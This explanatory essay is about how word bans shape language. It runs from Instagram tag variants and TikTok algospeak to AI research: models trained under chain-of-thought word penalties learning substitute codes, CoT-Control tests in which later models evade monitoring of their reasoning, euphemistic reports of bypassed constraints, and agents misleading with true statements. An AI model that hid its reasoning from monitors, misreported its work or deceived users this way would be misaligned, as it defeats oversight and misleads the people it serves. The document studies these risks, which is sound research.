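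The headline of Georgia Tech's press release about the first study, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), adds that the ban "makes it worse". The researchers had found that content under the variant tags mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than content from the wider community. However, the people most committed to the community were also more likely to use variants, so the difference could reflect who used these tags rather than the ban's effect on them. The comparison also doesn't show how much of this material people would have posted without a ban. Chancellor suggested leaving the tags searchable and putting links to help organisations on the page that opens when someone searches for them.

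### Homophones and algospeak

An altered spelling needs no prior agreement because a reader can work out the original word. The same is true of homophones in Chinese, where many words sound alike but are written with different characters. Users of the microblogging site Sina Weibo have written homophones in place of censored words. In *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions*, Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert (2015) found that most of the native speakers they asked could understand nearly all posts altered this way.

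People on the video platform TikTok call this kind of rewording algospeak, which is wording that human viewers will understand but automatic moderation will not. Drug slang, by contrast, is meant to shut other people out. For *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023) interviewed 19 TikTok creators and collected 70 examples, such as "le$bean" for "lesbian". The creators tried to anticipate how the algorithm would interpret a video, but they also had to make sure their intended viewers could still find them. Many thought the algorithm restricted their subjects unfairly.

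Interviews are better evidence of what creators believe about a filter than of what it does. General Motors employees had a list of words to avoid, but a creator whose video reaches few people can't tell whether a word was responsible, so some algospeak may be meant to avoid bans that don't exist.

### What a codeword costs

A change that hides a word from a filter may also hide it from readers. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) tried to measure the two effects separately. They wrote 20 sentences of common misinformation about COVID-19, each 10 to 15 words long. A language model, GPT-4o, picked out the six words in each sentence that did most to mark it as misinformation. A researcher then replaced one to five of these words, starting with the most important, using seven strategies that included codewords, paraphrases, emoji, abbreviations and respellings.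 Every combination of sentence, strategy and number of words replaced was included, for a total of 700 items.

Seven language models did two tasks with these items. In the detection task, a model had to decide whether a sentence contained misinformation. In the understanding task, it had to restore the words the researcher had replaced, and an answer counted only if it was at least 95% similar to the original.

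With codewords, GPT-4o-mini failed to detect most of the misinformation after about 2.7 replacements, but it failed to restore most of the replaced words after only about 0.85. When a single word was replaced, the model restored it in only 40% of cases. An appendix to the paper puts the detection threshold at 3.7, which would widen the gap. In all seven models, understanding failed after fewer codeword replacements than detection did.

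Fillies and colleagues treat the writer's problem as choosing the number of changes, d, that maximises

U(d) × (1 − D(d))

where U is the share of readers who understand the message and D is the probability that the filter flags it. If understanding and detection are independent, the product is the share of readers that a message both reaches and informs. The curves they fitted to GPT-4o-mini's results put it at about 2% with one codeword and below 0.1% with two. The second codeword gets more messages past the filter, but almost nobody can read them.

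If instead every reader already knows the codewords, U stays close to 1 while the filter's curve is unchanged, and the product rises to about 26% with two codewords and 61% with three. A shared convention therefore helps the writer far more than a cleverer codeword does. Without one, readers stop understanding a codeword before the filter stops detecting it. A sentence that passes the filter but means nothing to its readers doesn't count as disguised content, because those readers can't recover the content.

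With respellings, by contrast, GPT-4o-mini could usually restore the original words, but it could also usually still recognise the misinformation. When the researcher swapped letters for other characters, the model flagged over 80% of the sentences, even with five altered words. Filters can also learn respellings directly. *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* (Huertas-García, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector, trained on simulated examples, that scored 0.88 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy. In 2012, Instagram banned particular tags, so users could escape the ban by changing a single letter.

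The experiment's main weakness is that its readers were language models instead of people, and several of the models were small or old by the standards of late 2026. The test of understanding was also strict. A person can follow a paraphrase without guessing which word it replaced, so the paraphrases probably reduced understanding less than the scores suggest. This strictness matters less for arbitrary codewords, but the models were given each sentence on its own, whereas people see a codeword many times and can ask what it means. Fillies and colleagues expect their thresholds to shift with shared background, and they describe the work, which used 20 English sentences on one topic, as a proof of concept.

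### Simulated users under moderation

Few researchers can watch a community form a convention from the first message, so some have simulated the process with language models. In *Language Evolution for Evading Social Media Regulation via LLM-based Multi-agent Simulation*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2024) had pairs of models exchange information while a supervising model, helped by a keyword filter, stopped any conversation that broke a rule. In one game, each participant had to convey a number between 1 and 100 under a ban on all content related to numbers. After each round, the participants reviewed what had gone wrong and wrote themselves new guidelines. Their weights never changed, so they learned only through these guidelines.

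Conversations lasted longer as the rounds went on, and the guesses improved. GPT-4's conversations lasted as long after seven rounds as GPT-3.5's did after seventeen. The participants mostly used metaphors. One participant that had to convey 58 described a seesaw balanced in mid-air, which suggests a number near the middle. Its partner had to convey 32 and described the edge of a precipice, a much poorer clue, and the guess for 32 was less accurate.

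Two further scenarios used different subjects. In one, participants arranging a forbidden pet sale could describe the animal, and they conveyed more because a real parrot has many recognisable details. In the other, a forum debate about releasing treated water from a nuclear plant, GPT-4 eventually used metaphors, while GPT-3.5, under the same ban, kept writing literally and left out direct references to the water.

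*Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, used four models and ran each condition 15 times, with 50 rounds per run. Participants now kept a pool of strategies and combined or discarded them according to how well they had worked. In the pet-trade game, participants called a parrot a "tropical chatterbird" and Japanese yen "Rising Sun coins". A four-digit password was much harder to convey, and accuracy in that game stayed low.

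The agents rarely invented true codewords. Cai and colleagues suggest that the models' training favours mainstream wording, and that their training data may contain too few examples of the covert language of particular communities. The trade-off between understanding and detection would also predict this result. Without an agreed code, a listener can use general knowledge to understand "tropical chatterbird" at once, but has no way to interpret an arbitrary word.

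Forty people rated a sample of the conversations, giving average scores of at least 3.4 out of 5 on most measures, including how easily they grasped the hidden meaning. These ratings partly make up for the lack of human readers in the study by Fillies and colleagues. However, the sample contained only successful conversations by one model, GPT-4o, and the raters knew that the speakers were writing under moderation. Readers who didn't know this might think the chatterbird was just a whimsical detail.

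Any conversation that the supervisor interrupted scored zero, so the reported accuracy could rise simply because more conversations reached the end, even if the participants got no better at explaining themselves. Results also fluctuated from round to round, and the researchers ran no formal statistical tests.

These simulations show that language models can quickly find indirect wordings when told to communicate without being detected. They can't show whether a model would do so without that instruction, because the instruction supplies the motive. Private conversations between two agents also can't show how a codeword spreads to other people.

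### From speakers to trained systems

The TikTok creators knew about the filter and chose their words with it in mind, whereas a system in training can learn to reword a banned subject without knowing that a filter exists. People can also respond to a ban in ways that a training reward may never encourage. They can ask what the rule is for, agree with it and drop the subject, or they can hint at the subject without stating it, as politicians do with dog whistles.

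People's codewords also work only if other people learn them. The hashtag variants depended on a community that searched for them and rewarded them with likes. In training, the audience is whatever determines the reward, and that can be the model itself when it uses its own written reasoning to reach an answer. The model doesn't have to recruit this audience, which removes the main drawback of codewords that Fillies and colleagues measured.

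The clearest difference between the human cases and the experiment by Jiang and colleagues is speed. The disability association changed its terms four times in 131 years, and Instagram's variants spread over two and a half years. In the experiment, the word-based detector failed within 240 training steps. Instagram's moderators could have updated their list as new tags appeared, but a developer who checks a word list only between training runs may find that the model already uses words that aren't on it.

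## What language models do when words are banned

In their multiplication experiment, Skaf and colleagues banned a sign, trained a model, looked at what it wrote instead, and trained again with a longer list of bans, much as a developer might extend a word list between training runs. Their prompts didn't ask the model to hide anything, so the substitutes came from the training pressure. A ban written into a prompt, by contrast, leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it tests how well the model can follow a stated rule.

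### Three lists for one sign

The model had three billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind commercial chatbots. It had to multiply two numbers, such as 234 and 789, and needed to write out intermediate steps to do so correctly. A program searched those steps for banned strings and lowered the model's reward for any it found.

The model's first substitute was "times". The second list banned seven strings, including "times", "x", "by" and "prod", and the model switched to "\cdot", a typesetting command for the multiplication dot. The researchers then asked a language model to write the longest list, but that list left out an asterisk lookalike, which became the model's last substitute. The three runs took about 60, 80 and 110 minutes, so the longer lists may have delayed the substitution, but they didn't stop it.

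Anyone who read the steps would have understood all three versions. The order also fits the optimum formula if the original model wrote "times" more often than "\cdot", and "\cdot" more often than a rare Unicode character.

### What the coin-flip reward favoured

The coin task had fewer ready-made substitutes. The prompt gives the side a coin starts on and then describes each flip only in relation to the one before, for example as landing on a different side. The program penalised "Heads" and "Tails" from early in training, then "Head" and "Tail", and finally the single letters "H" and "T". One run ended up using "R" and "L" instead, and others used "S" and "D" or "P" and "D".

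The full reward had more terms than r = r_task − p_CoT. A correct answer scored 1, and a wrong answer in the right format scored 0.1. Using n strings from the first list reduced the reward by 1 − exp(−0.075n), a penalty that grows with every string but never exceeds 1. A response of 30 tokens or fewer lost another 2 points. Under these rules, four ways of answering have the following average rewards.

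| Way of answering | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer after reasoning that uses "Heads" or "Tails" ten times | 0.47 |
| Guess after more than 30 tokens of irrelevant text | 0.55 |
| Guess with almost no text | −1.45 |
| Correct answer after reasoning that uses permitted letters | 1.00 |

Skaf and colleagues added the length rule to stop the model from avoiding the penalty by barely writing. Without it, a guess with almost no text would also earn 0.55, more than ordinary reasoning with ten banned words. The rule makes sense in a study of codewords, but it also discourages the model from giving up written reasoning and doing the task worse, which could happen in practice.

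Even with this help and extensive tuning to encourage exploration, only one of the three final runs reached the maximum reward. The model learned faster and more reliably when the researchers told it to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. It also learned faster when they mixed ready-made coded solutions into the training batches, and the effect grew as their share rose to 10%. The researchers call this weak evidence that current models have trouble discovering a true code by themselves. The model needed no such help in the multiplication task, where it already knew several other signs.

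### Testing whether the letters matter

When Skaf and colleagues forced a fixed "R" or "L" into the model's reasoning on 320 coin problems, accuracy fell almost to chance. In its responses, the model continued from the inserted letter as though the coin were on that side, which explains the drop.

The test shows that the model uses the letters when they are present. Skaf and colleagues go slightly further and conclude that it needs them. But a false letter could mislead even a model that would have managed without letters, so a test of need would have to remove the letters rather than replace them with false ones.

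### Writer and reader in one model

A model that uses a code in its own reasoning doesn't have to teach it to an audience, because each token it writes becomes part of its input for the next. If it writes "R" for heads, the same parameters that produced the "R" also interpret it a few words later. When the final answer is correct, the reward reinforces both writing the code and interpreting it. If the model writes "R" for heads but later treats it as tails, the answer is usually wrong, and training doesn't reinforce that combination.

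The coin task also needs only a very simple code. The model has to match a letter to an ordinary word only at the start, when it reads the coin's first side in the prompt, and at the end, when it names the last side in its answer. In between, it only has to keep the letter or switch to the other one. Any two letters would work, which may be why different runs ended with different pairs.

This advantage disappears when somebody else has to understand the text. The chatbot in the kettle shop earns its reward only if customers understand "a Tuesday kettle", and training the chatbot doesn't teach them the phrase. Arbitrary codewords are therefore more likely in a model's reasoning than in its replies to users. Synonyms can appear in either, since readers already know them.

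### Names that training never penalised

In a further experiment, Skaf and colleagues tested whether a model learns particular substitutes or a general way of substituting. A seven-billion-parameter model read short stories and answered questions about what the characters knew or believed, such as where one character thinks another will look for a briefcase. Training penalized the model for using characters' names in its reasoning. The test stories included names that never appeared in training. The researchers ran the experiment ten times with different random seeds and, at regular intervals, checked by hand how the model referred to the characters in the test stories.

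The model used fewer names in the test stories too, and substitutes appeared there almost as soon as the penalties began. It wrote initials, nicknames such as "Addy", neutral nouns such as "person", names in capitals, and sometimes Chinese. In some responses it called a character "Raz", for no reason the researchers could identify. Accuracy dropped when names had almost vanished from the reasoning and recovered as the substitutes spread. The use of real names then settled at an intermediate level.

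Armstrong hoped that a system could learn what a set of specific prohibitions had in common. The model in this experiment partly did this, treating the penalised names as examples of a class and avoiding other names as well. But it also applied the workaround to the whole class. Even when a penalty generalises beyond the listed words, the content can remain in the output if the reward still depends on it.

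The evidence here is weaker than in the coin task. The researchers didn't force false substitutes into the reasoning, so the claim that the model relied on its substitutes rests mainly on the dip and recovery in accuracy. Some of the reasoning was also muddled. In one response, the model treated a character's name in the question as a typing error and continued with someone else's name. Other responses contained nonsense syllables or no recognisable substitute. When the model confuses characters, it has lost some of the content, even if it often answers yes-or-no questions correctly.

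Earlier versions of the experiment went wrong because the outcome of the ban depended on details of the prompt and the reward that had little to do with the names. In one version, the prompt asked for the final answer in lower case, and the model began to write names in lower case too, which the string search missed. The researchers removed the instruction because it had led the model to this substitute. In another, the reward was the sum of a score for answering and a score for avoiding names, and the model produced random words that weren't names without attempting the question. The researchers then combined the two scores so that neglecting either one gave a low total.

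### How far the training results reach

A string search is about the weakest check a developer could choose. A language model judging the meaning of the reasoning would have recognised "times" and could probably have worked out "R" and "L". With such a judge, the substitutes that Skaf and colleagues found would have received less reward, and the model being trained might have found others, stopped reasoning in writing, or continued to incur the penalty. A larger model might also find codes that a small one never samples. These results therefore show that training pressure can cause substitution, but not how often it would in the training of a commercial model.

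Skaf and colleagues also worry that penalizing something trivial, such as swearing in the reasoning, could teach a model a habit of substituting words that it later applies to serious matters. They didn't test this. Generalizing from one set of names to another is a much smaller step than generalizing from swearing to sabotage, and names are an unusually clear class.

### Forbidden words in a prompt

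Developers more often ban words by instruction than by penalty, as OpenAI did with goblins in one of its models. In the party game Taboo, a player describes a word for others to guess without using several closely related words listed on the card. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models, Google's Gemma 3 4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, on 194 Italian Taboo cards. Without a ban, only a quarter to a third of the descriptions would have been legal. With the forbidden words in the prompt, the share rose to 91.2% for Gemma. For gpt-oss-20b, it was 97.4% when the model reasoned first and 72.2% when it didn't.

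The prompt also banned words that share a root with a forbidden word. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned first, it never used a forbidden word itself, but it sometimes used one of these related words. People make the same mistake. Only 82.1% of the descriptions that human players improvised avoided both forbidden and related words, compared with 97.5% of those they wrote carefully.

Candussio and colleagues compared the instruction with two stronger interventions. The first was a program that blocked forbidden words as the model wrote. The second, tried only on Gemma, left the forbidden words out of the prompt and pushed the model's activations away from the patterns associated with those words. Eight people then tried to guess the target words from the models' descriptions.

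| How the ban was applied | Legal descriptions (Gemma) | Correct human guesses (models pooled) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 91.2% | 23.4% |
| Program that blocks words | 96.4–98.5% | 38.1% |
| Change to the activations | 55.7% | 31.0% |

Candussio and colleagues suggest that a model told to avoid certain words becomes overcautious and gives vague descriptions, whereas a model that can't produce the obvious word has to find a precise paraphrase. Each guessing rate is based on only a few dozen guesses, so chance could explain part of the difference. Still, the results show that a model can follow an instruction to avoid words but fail to convey much of the meaning, even when conveying it is the task.

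The human players did much better. Other people guessed correctly from 85% of their written descriptions and 95% of their spoken ones, although these were for different cards and speakers could adjust their clues as they went. At least for two fairly small models working in Italian, the low scores therefore reflect poor paraphrasing more than a limit on what anyone can convey under such a ban.

The blocking program came in two versions. The cruder one blocked in advance any token that shared its beginning with a forbidden word, which ruled out too much. One card forbade the exclamation "per la miseria". "Per" and "la" are among the most common words in Italian, so the program blocked 2,171 tokens, including prepositions, articles and pieces of unrelated words. The other version let the model complete a forbidden word, then went back and made it choose again.

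*Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) suggests that a language model can follow a ban on specific words more fully than a ban on a style. It examines AI companions whose instructions prohibited poetic and lyrical expression and named specific words to avoid. Those words were 9 to 15 times rarer, per character, in the companions' replies than in a kind of text that the prohibition didn't cover. But the companions still used an ellipsis, which the instructions also forbade by name, in 13.0% of replies. Words about sound appeared in 18.2% of the messages that the companions started themselves, compared with 3.5% of the messages from human participants. The study covers a single open model, and the two kinds of text had different prompts, so the ban may not explain the whole difference in word frequency.

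### Forbidden words in the reasoning

These instructions all applied to text written for other people, and results are very different when an instruction applies to the chain of thought. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each combines a problem from an existing benchmark, such as a science question or a programming task, with an instruction about how to reason. The model might have to avoid certain keywords relevant to the problem, write only in lower case, or add a given word to every sentence. A model's controllability is the share of its chains of thought that follow the instruction.

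Across 13 models, controllability ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so they hadn't misunderstood the task. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised controllability slightly. An automatic search for better prompts also raised it on the instructions used in the search, but mostly not on new kinds of instruction, such as a ban on spaces between words.

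Larger models scored somewhat higher, and longer reasoning lowered the scores. Part of the effect of length may be that a single slip breaks a ban, and longer text gives more chances for one. If a model had a 99% chance of avoiding a keyword in each sentence, independently, its chain of thought would be clean 82% of the time over 20 sentences but only 37% of the time over 100. The 97.4% in the Taboo study therefore isn't directly comparable, because those descriptions had a 30-word limit and the check ignored the reasoning before them.

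OpenAI took the low scores as good news for developers who read chains of thought to detect misbehaviour, but acknowledged that it didn't know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low.

### Later models

Compliance rates soon rose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, compares three of the company's models on the question-answering part of CoT-Control. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. The increase appeared in all eight types of instruction. Without the length restriction, a model that writes less would have an advantage. Because of that restriction, the 60.9% shouldn't be compared directly with the 15.4% from March.

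In one example, the models were told to alternate capital and small letters throughout their reasoning. GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning on whether and how to comply, and then failed. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote less and eventually switched from prose to a mostly symbolic calculation, but it also failed. GPT-6 Astra wrote its whole physics calculation in alternating letters. All three gave the right answer.

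Another instruction banned a topic instead of a form. It told the model to think about anything except the question, which asked for the official known as the "masked man on the white horse". GPT-6 Astra described sunlight crossing a wooden desk and a mug near a window, then gave the correct name. The description probably contained no coded reasoning, since the model may have simply remembered the answer. OpenAI found that controllability rose together with the ability to solve problems without written reasoning, and saw no sign that GPT-6 Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text.

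The effect of reinforcement learning also seems to have changed. In the March study, the controllability of a small open model fell more than tenfold while it trained on mathematics. GPT-6 Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, although OpenAI was fairly confident that it had put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability. Developers therefore can't rely on more training to keep the scores low. The trend also continued past September. GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, according to an OpenAI summary quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

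### What the ability implies

CoT-Control measures whether a model can control its reasoning when a user openly asks it to. Following such a request isn't deception, though the same ability would be useful for deceiving the user. To disguise its reasoning deliberately, a model would also need a reason to use this ability without being asked. A high score means the model has the ability, but is not evidence that it has deliberately disguised its reasoning.

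A low controllability score gives only limited reassurance, because disguise doesn't have to be deliberate. In experiments by Skaf and colleagues, training made a small model switch to new words without being told to. In its March study, OpenAI similarly warns that optimising chains of thought directly could make them less informative even if controllability is low.

The two routes could reinforce each other. The coin-flip model learned a code more reliably when its prompt suggested one, probably because it then produced coded reasoning often enough for training to reward it. A model that controls its reasoning well and knows which words carry a penalty might try substitutes without being prompted to. That would remove much of the difficulty that stopped two of the three coin-flip runs, but nobody has shown this effect in the experiments described here.

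GPT-6 Astra also sometimes used milder language without being asked. In programming tasks that a model could pass only by breaking a stated constraint, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to write that it was bypassing the constraint, while GPT-6 Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary modularisation (dividing code into separate parts). OpenAI calls this "mildly euphemistic framing" and says that it isn't necessarily deliberate. Neither a controllability score nor a word list can show whether it is, because an honest programmer would also write "modularisation".

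## Implicature and the limits of filtering text

A euphemism such as "modularisation" still refers to the thing it softens, so a reader who knows the subject can identify the word. But if a customer asks about a red kettle and the shop assistant replies, "the blue one is very reliable", no word in the reply refers to a defect. The customer infers the defect from the assistant's choice of reply, so a filter that looks for mentions of defects will miss the reply.

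### What is said and what is implicated

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of such inferences in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He separates what a speaker says, which depends closely on the conventional meaning of the words, from what the speaker implicates. In one example, A asks B how a mutual friend is getting on in his job at a bank, and B replies that the friend likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. B implicates that the friend might be dishonest without saying so.

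Grice's explanation starts from the Cooperative Principle, the expectation that people contribute what the conversation requires. Four groups of maxims make this more specific. Speakers should give as much information as the purpose needs (quantity), avoid saying what they believe is false or have no evidence for (quality), be relevant (relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (manner). When a remark seems to break a maxim, the listener looks for something the speaker might believe that would make the remark cooperative.

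In the shop, the customer asked about the red kettle, so a remark about the blue one looks irrelevant. But the assistant knows the stock and seems to be trying to help. The remark helps only if the assistant thinks the customer shouldn't buy the red kettle. The assistant can expect the customer to work this out and does nothing to prevent it.

Saying too little can have the same effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* quotes Grice's example of a teacher who recommends a student for a philosophy job by praising only his English and his regular attendance at tutorials. The reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy, although a search of the letter for criticism would find none.

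Several properties of implicatures make them hard to filter. A speaker can cancel one by adding a few words. "The blue kettle is very reliable" may imply that the red one isn't, but adding "and so is the red one" removes that implication, so the same words can carry the forbidden content in one text and not in another. Rewording usually doesn't remove an implicature, because it comes from the meaning of the statement rather than its wording. Banning "reliable" would only lead the assistant to call the blue kettle dependable. A statement can also be true while its implicature is false, so checking each sentence for accuracy doesn't settle whether the text misleads.

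Grice's theory doesn't supply a procedure that a filter could run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two problems. First, people draw implicatures even from speakers they don't expect to cooperate. A defendant asked whether he was in the bank on the day of the robbery may reply that he took his mother to the hospital that day. This implicates that he wasn't in the bank, though nobody supposes that he wants to help the prosecutor. Second, Gricean reasoning predicts implicatures that speakers don't intend. "Some athletes smoke" normally implicates that not all do, because the speaker could have made the stronger statement. By the same logic, it should implicate that it is false that several do, but hardly anyone means that. A filter that applied the maxims mechanically would therefore flag many meanings that speakers didn't intend.

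### Deniability

Hinting is less efficient than plain speech and easier to misunderstand. In *The logic of indirect speech*, Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008) argue that people still hint because a listener may turn out to be an opponent. Their main example is a driver who has run a red light and wants to bribe the police officer, but doesn't know whether the officer is honest. The driver can keep quiet, offer money outright, or suggest that it might be best to "take care of it here".

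Suppose that a ticket costs the driver $200, a bribe $50 and an arrest $5,000, and that half of all officers are honest.

| What the driver does | Cost with a corrupt officer | Cost with an honest officer | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps quiet | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Offers a bribe outright | $50 | $5,000 | $2,525 |
| Hints at a bribe | $50 | $200 | $125 |

With these figures, an outright offer beats keeping quiet only if fewer than about 3% of officers are honest. The hint does better than both because the corrupt officer accepts it and the honest one can't prove anything.

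This result depends on honest and corrupt officers reacting differently to the same words. If honest officers arrested on a hint as readily as corrupt ones accepted it, hinting would lose its advantage. Pinker and colleagues argue that honest officers hold back because innocent drivers sometimes make the same remarks, and a false arrest has serious consequences. The owner of a text filter who wants to avoid blocking ordinary speech is in much the same position, so a phrase is safer as a hint the more often innocent people use it.

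People also hint when nobody is fooled, as with an invitation to come up and see some etchings. Pinker and colleagues suggest that an explicit proposal creates common knowledge, where each person knows that the other knows, and so on without end. After a hint, both can act as if nothing had happened. Outsiders can also understand an explicit proposal without the context that a hint requires. Deniability can therefore work against an outsider, such as an enforcer reading transcripts, even when it fails against the listener. *Communication and deniability* adds that an audience may avoid arguing about what a speaker intended, because speakers can always claim to know their own intentions best.

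A penalty on explicit statements gives a model in training the same incentive to hint, even though it has no accusation to fear.

### How a known ban makes a permitted sentence informative

Rational speech act models turn this kind of reasoning into arithmetic. Achimova, Franke and Butz (2025), in *The alignment model of indirect communication*, extend the framework to speakers who don't know the listener's opinion, such as someone who calls an election result "interesting" when she really finds it amazing, so that she can retreat if the listener disagrees. A basic model has three parts:

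1. A literal listener takes each sentence at face value and rules out only the situations in which it is false.
2. A speaker chooses among the true sentences, giving each a weight equal to the probability that the literal listener would then assign to the actual situation.
3. A real listener knows how the speaker chooses and uses Bayes' rule to work back from the sentence to the situation.

Suppose that half the kettles in the shop are defective and the assistant wants customers to know which ones. "It is defective" is true only of a defective kettle, and "it is fine" is true only of a good one. "Consider other models" is acceptable advice in either case, so a literal listener who hears it still assigns a 50% probability to the kettle being defective.

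Without a ban, when the kettle is defective, an assistant gives "it is defective" a weight of 1 and "consider other models" a weight of 0.5, so their probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3 after dividing by the total. When the kettle is good, "it is fine" has a probability of 2/3 and "consider other models" again has 1/3. The vague sentence is equally likely in both cases, so a customer who hears it still puts the chance of a defect at 50%.

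Now the owner bans "it is defective". With a defective kettle, the assistant can only say "consider other models", so its probability rises to 1. With a good kettle it stays at 1/3. A customer who knows about the ban therefore calculates

P(defective | "consider other models") = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 75%

The same sentence is now evidence of a defect because the ban removed the alternative. The evidence is stronger when the assistant tries harder to be informative. If we raise the weights to the fourth power, the figure is 94%.

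If the assistant can stay silent instead of recommending other models, a customer who knows about the ban infers from silence the same 75% probability that the kettle isn't good. If both options are available, the probability after either one is 67%, because an assistant with a good kettle now has two vague options and is vague more often.

The next table also shows how often customers would judge a kettle correctly if they always chose the more likely condition, and guessed when the two were equally likely.

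| Rule in the shop | Customer's estimate of a defect after "consider other models" | Kettles judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | 50% | 83% |
| "It is defective" banned, customer knows | 75% | 83% |
| "It is defective" banned, customer doesn't know | 50% | 67% |
| Every comment on condition banned | 50% | 50% |

In this model, customers who know about the ban are right as often as before, though they are less certain and their only mistakes are now rejecting good kettles. Customers who have never heard of the ban do worse. They take the vague sentence at face value, although three quarters of the kettles it describes are defective.

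These numbers assume an assistant who follows the rule's exact wording but still wants to inform the customer. If the assistant would rather sell the defective kettles, "consider other models" is no longer much evidence of anything. A customer who is unsure whether the ban exists reaches an estimate in between, which is 67% if they think the ban is as likely as not.

### Dog whistles

A dog whistle is wording that sounds ordinary to most of an audience but carries a further message for some of it. In his 2003 State of the Union address, US President George W. Bush spoke of the "wonder-working power" in the goodness and faith of the American people. Most listeners would have heard a rhetorical flourish, but those who knew the hymn "There Is Power in the Blood" could recognise its words.

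Grice describes a similar case in which two adults talk obscurely in front of a child so that only they understand. The child may well notice that they are hiding something, and the adult listener also gathers that the subject shouldn't be passed on. A dog whistle is harder to notice because outsiders can read it as a complete, ordinary statement. This also sets it apart from algospeak, whose odd spellings show everyone that the writer is avoiding something.

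"Consider other models" works as a dog whistle when only some customers know about the ban. On hearing the same words, those customers reach an estimate of 75%, while the rest reach 50%. If the owner tested the ban by asking passers-by what the assistant's replies conveyed, the passers-by would report nothing suspicious. To find out whether the ban removed the message or only disguised it, the owner would have to ask readers who know what the intended audience knows.

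### Whether language models mislead with true statements

The assistant's hints have so far helped customers reach the truth, but hints can also mislead. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) distinguishes three ways a language model can deceive: fabrication (producing false content), omission (leaving out relevant truths) and pragmatic distortion (making true statements that mislead through framing, emphasis or implicature). If a developer penalises only false statements, the argument about nearest permitted expressions implies that the model will shift from fabrication to the other two. Researchers have good evidence that models mislead in these ways, but much less evidence that penalising false statements causes it.

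The most detailed experiment is in *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026). In a simulated company, four employees have AI agents divide up the next round of work. Private messages show that two of them, Alice and Carol, refuse to work with a colleague, Bob, because he has harassed them, but one of the two has to work with him. The agents' instructions forbid them to "reveal or even hint at" anything an employee has shared privately, and another agent keeps asking them what the real obstacle is.

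Of 140 agents running on seven open models, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob. Of these, 41 made false claims, for example about how well their employee suited the other task. Another 66 made only true statements but presented a substitute reason as the real one. The remaining 28 deceived nobody, mostly by declining to explain, so agents could be honest without revealing confidential information. However, most of those runs ended with the work unassigned.

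Taraz and colleagues also varied the confidentiality instruction. Without one, 71% of agents disclosed the wish to avoid Bob, compared with 29% under the standard instruction and 1% under a stricter one. But banning the true reason made agents more likely to give a misleading one. The share that deceived nobody fell from 38% without an instruction to 20% with the standard one and 21% with the stricter one. Both misleading true statements and false claims became more common, although the instruction didn't mention false claims.

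A further test came closer to banning falsehood itself. The researchers compared 100 agents with and without an order never to lie on Alice's behalf. Similar numbers of agents made false claims in the two conditions (28 and 30), and similar numbers misled with true statements (34 and 38). The agents did not clearly shift from lies to misleading truths, but the order also failed to reduce lying, so the test is weak evidence of what an effective ban would do.

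In another version, Alice's agent could accept a movable four o'clock appointment and then cite it as the reason for missing Bob's meeting. It would be true that Alice was busy at four. GPT-5.6 Sol used this excuse in eight of ten runs. When Alice didn't want to avoid Bob, the agents usually offered to move the appointment, which suggests that they didn't regard it as fixed. In the main experiment, 11 of 20 GPT-5.6 Sol agents had made no deceptive statement, so a model may use a convenient reason even when it wouldn't invent one.

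All of this comes from one fictional office, and Taraz and colleagues don't claim that the rates would hold elsewhere. The labeling was fairly careful, though. People reviewed every case, and for the open models a misleading truth counted only if the agent's written reasoning showed that the agent was using it in place of the real reason.

Training can increase misleading truths even when nobody bans falsehood. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined shopping assistants built on small Llama models before and after training for user satisfaction. Training increased "paltering", the use of partial truths to mislead, by 57.8%. An example is praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk. The estimated effect of paltering on the value users obtained from their choices also worsened, from −0.49 to −0.89. Outright falsehood rose too, because the reward favoured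 whatever pleased the user, and a false claim did that as well as a misleading one. When one model had been told that a product lacked a feature, it claimed the opposite in 67.9% of cases after training, compared with 11.8% before.

The two forms also appear side by side in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), where models learned to write sales pitches that an audience would like. One kind of training added a vague reference to "high-quality materials" to a pitch, and another added a specific material, silicone, that the product description didn't mention. A legal team could object more easily to the silicone claim than to "high-quality".

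Other results suggest that some models produce misleading truths less easily than others. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports difficulty getting Llama 3.1 70B to produce distortion without instructions, though the study was planned to cover it alongside omission and fabrication. In customer-service simulations, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found that models used a narrower range of methods when they lied unprompted than when they were told to lie. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents playing a resource game without permission to lie still misstated their next move in 44% of declarations, so they hadn't switched to true statements.

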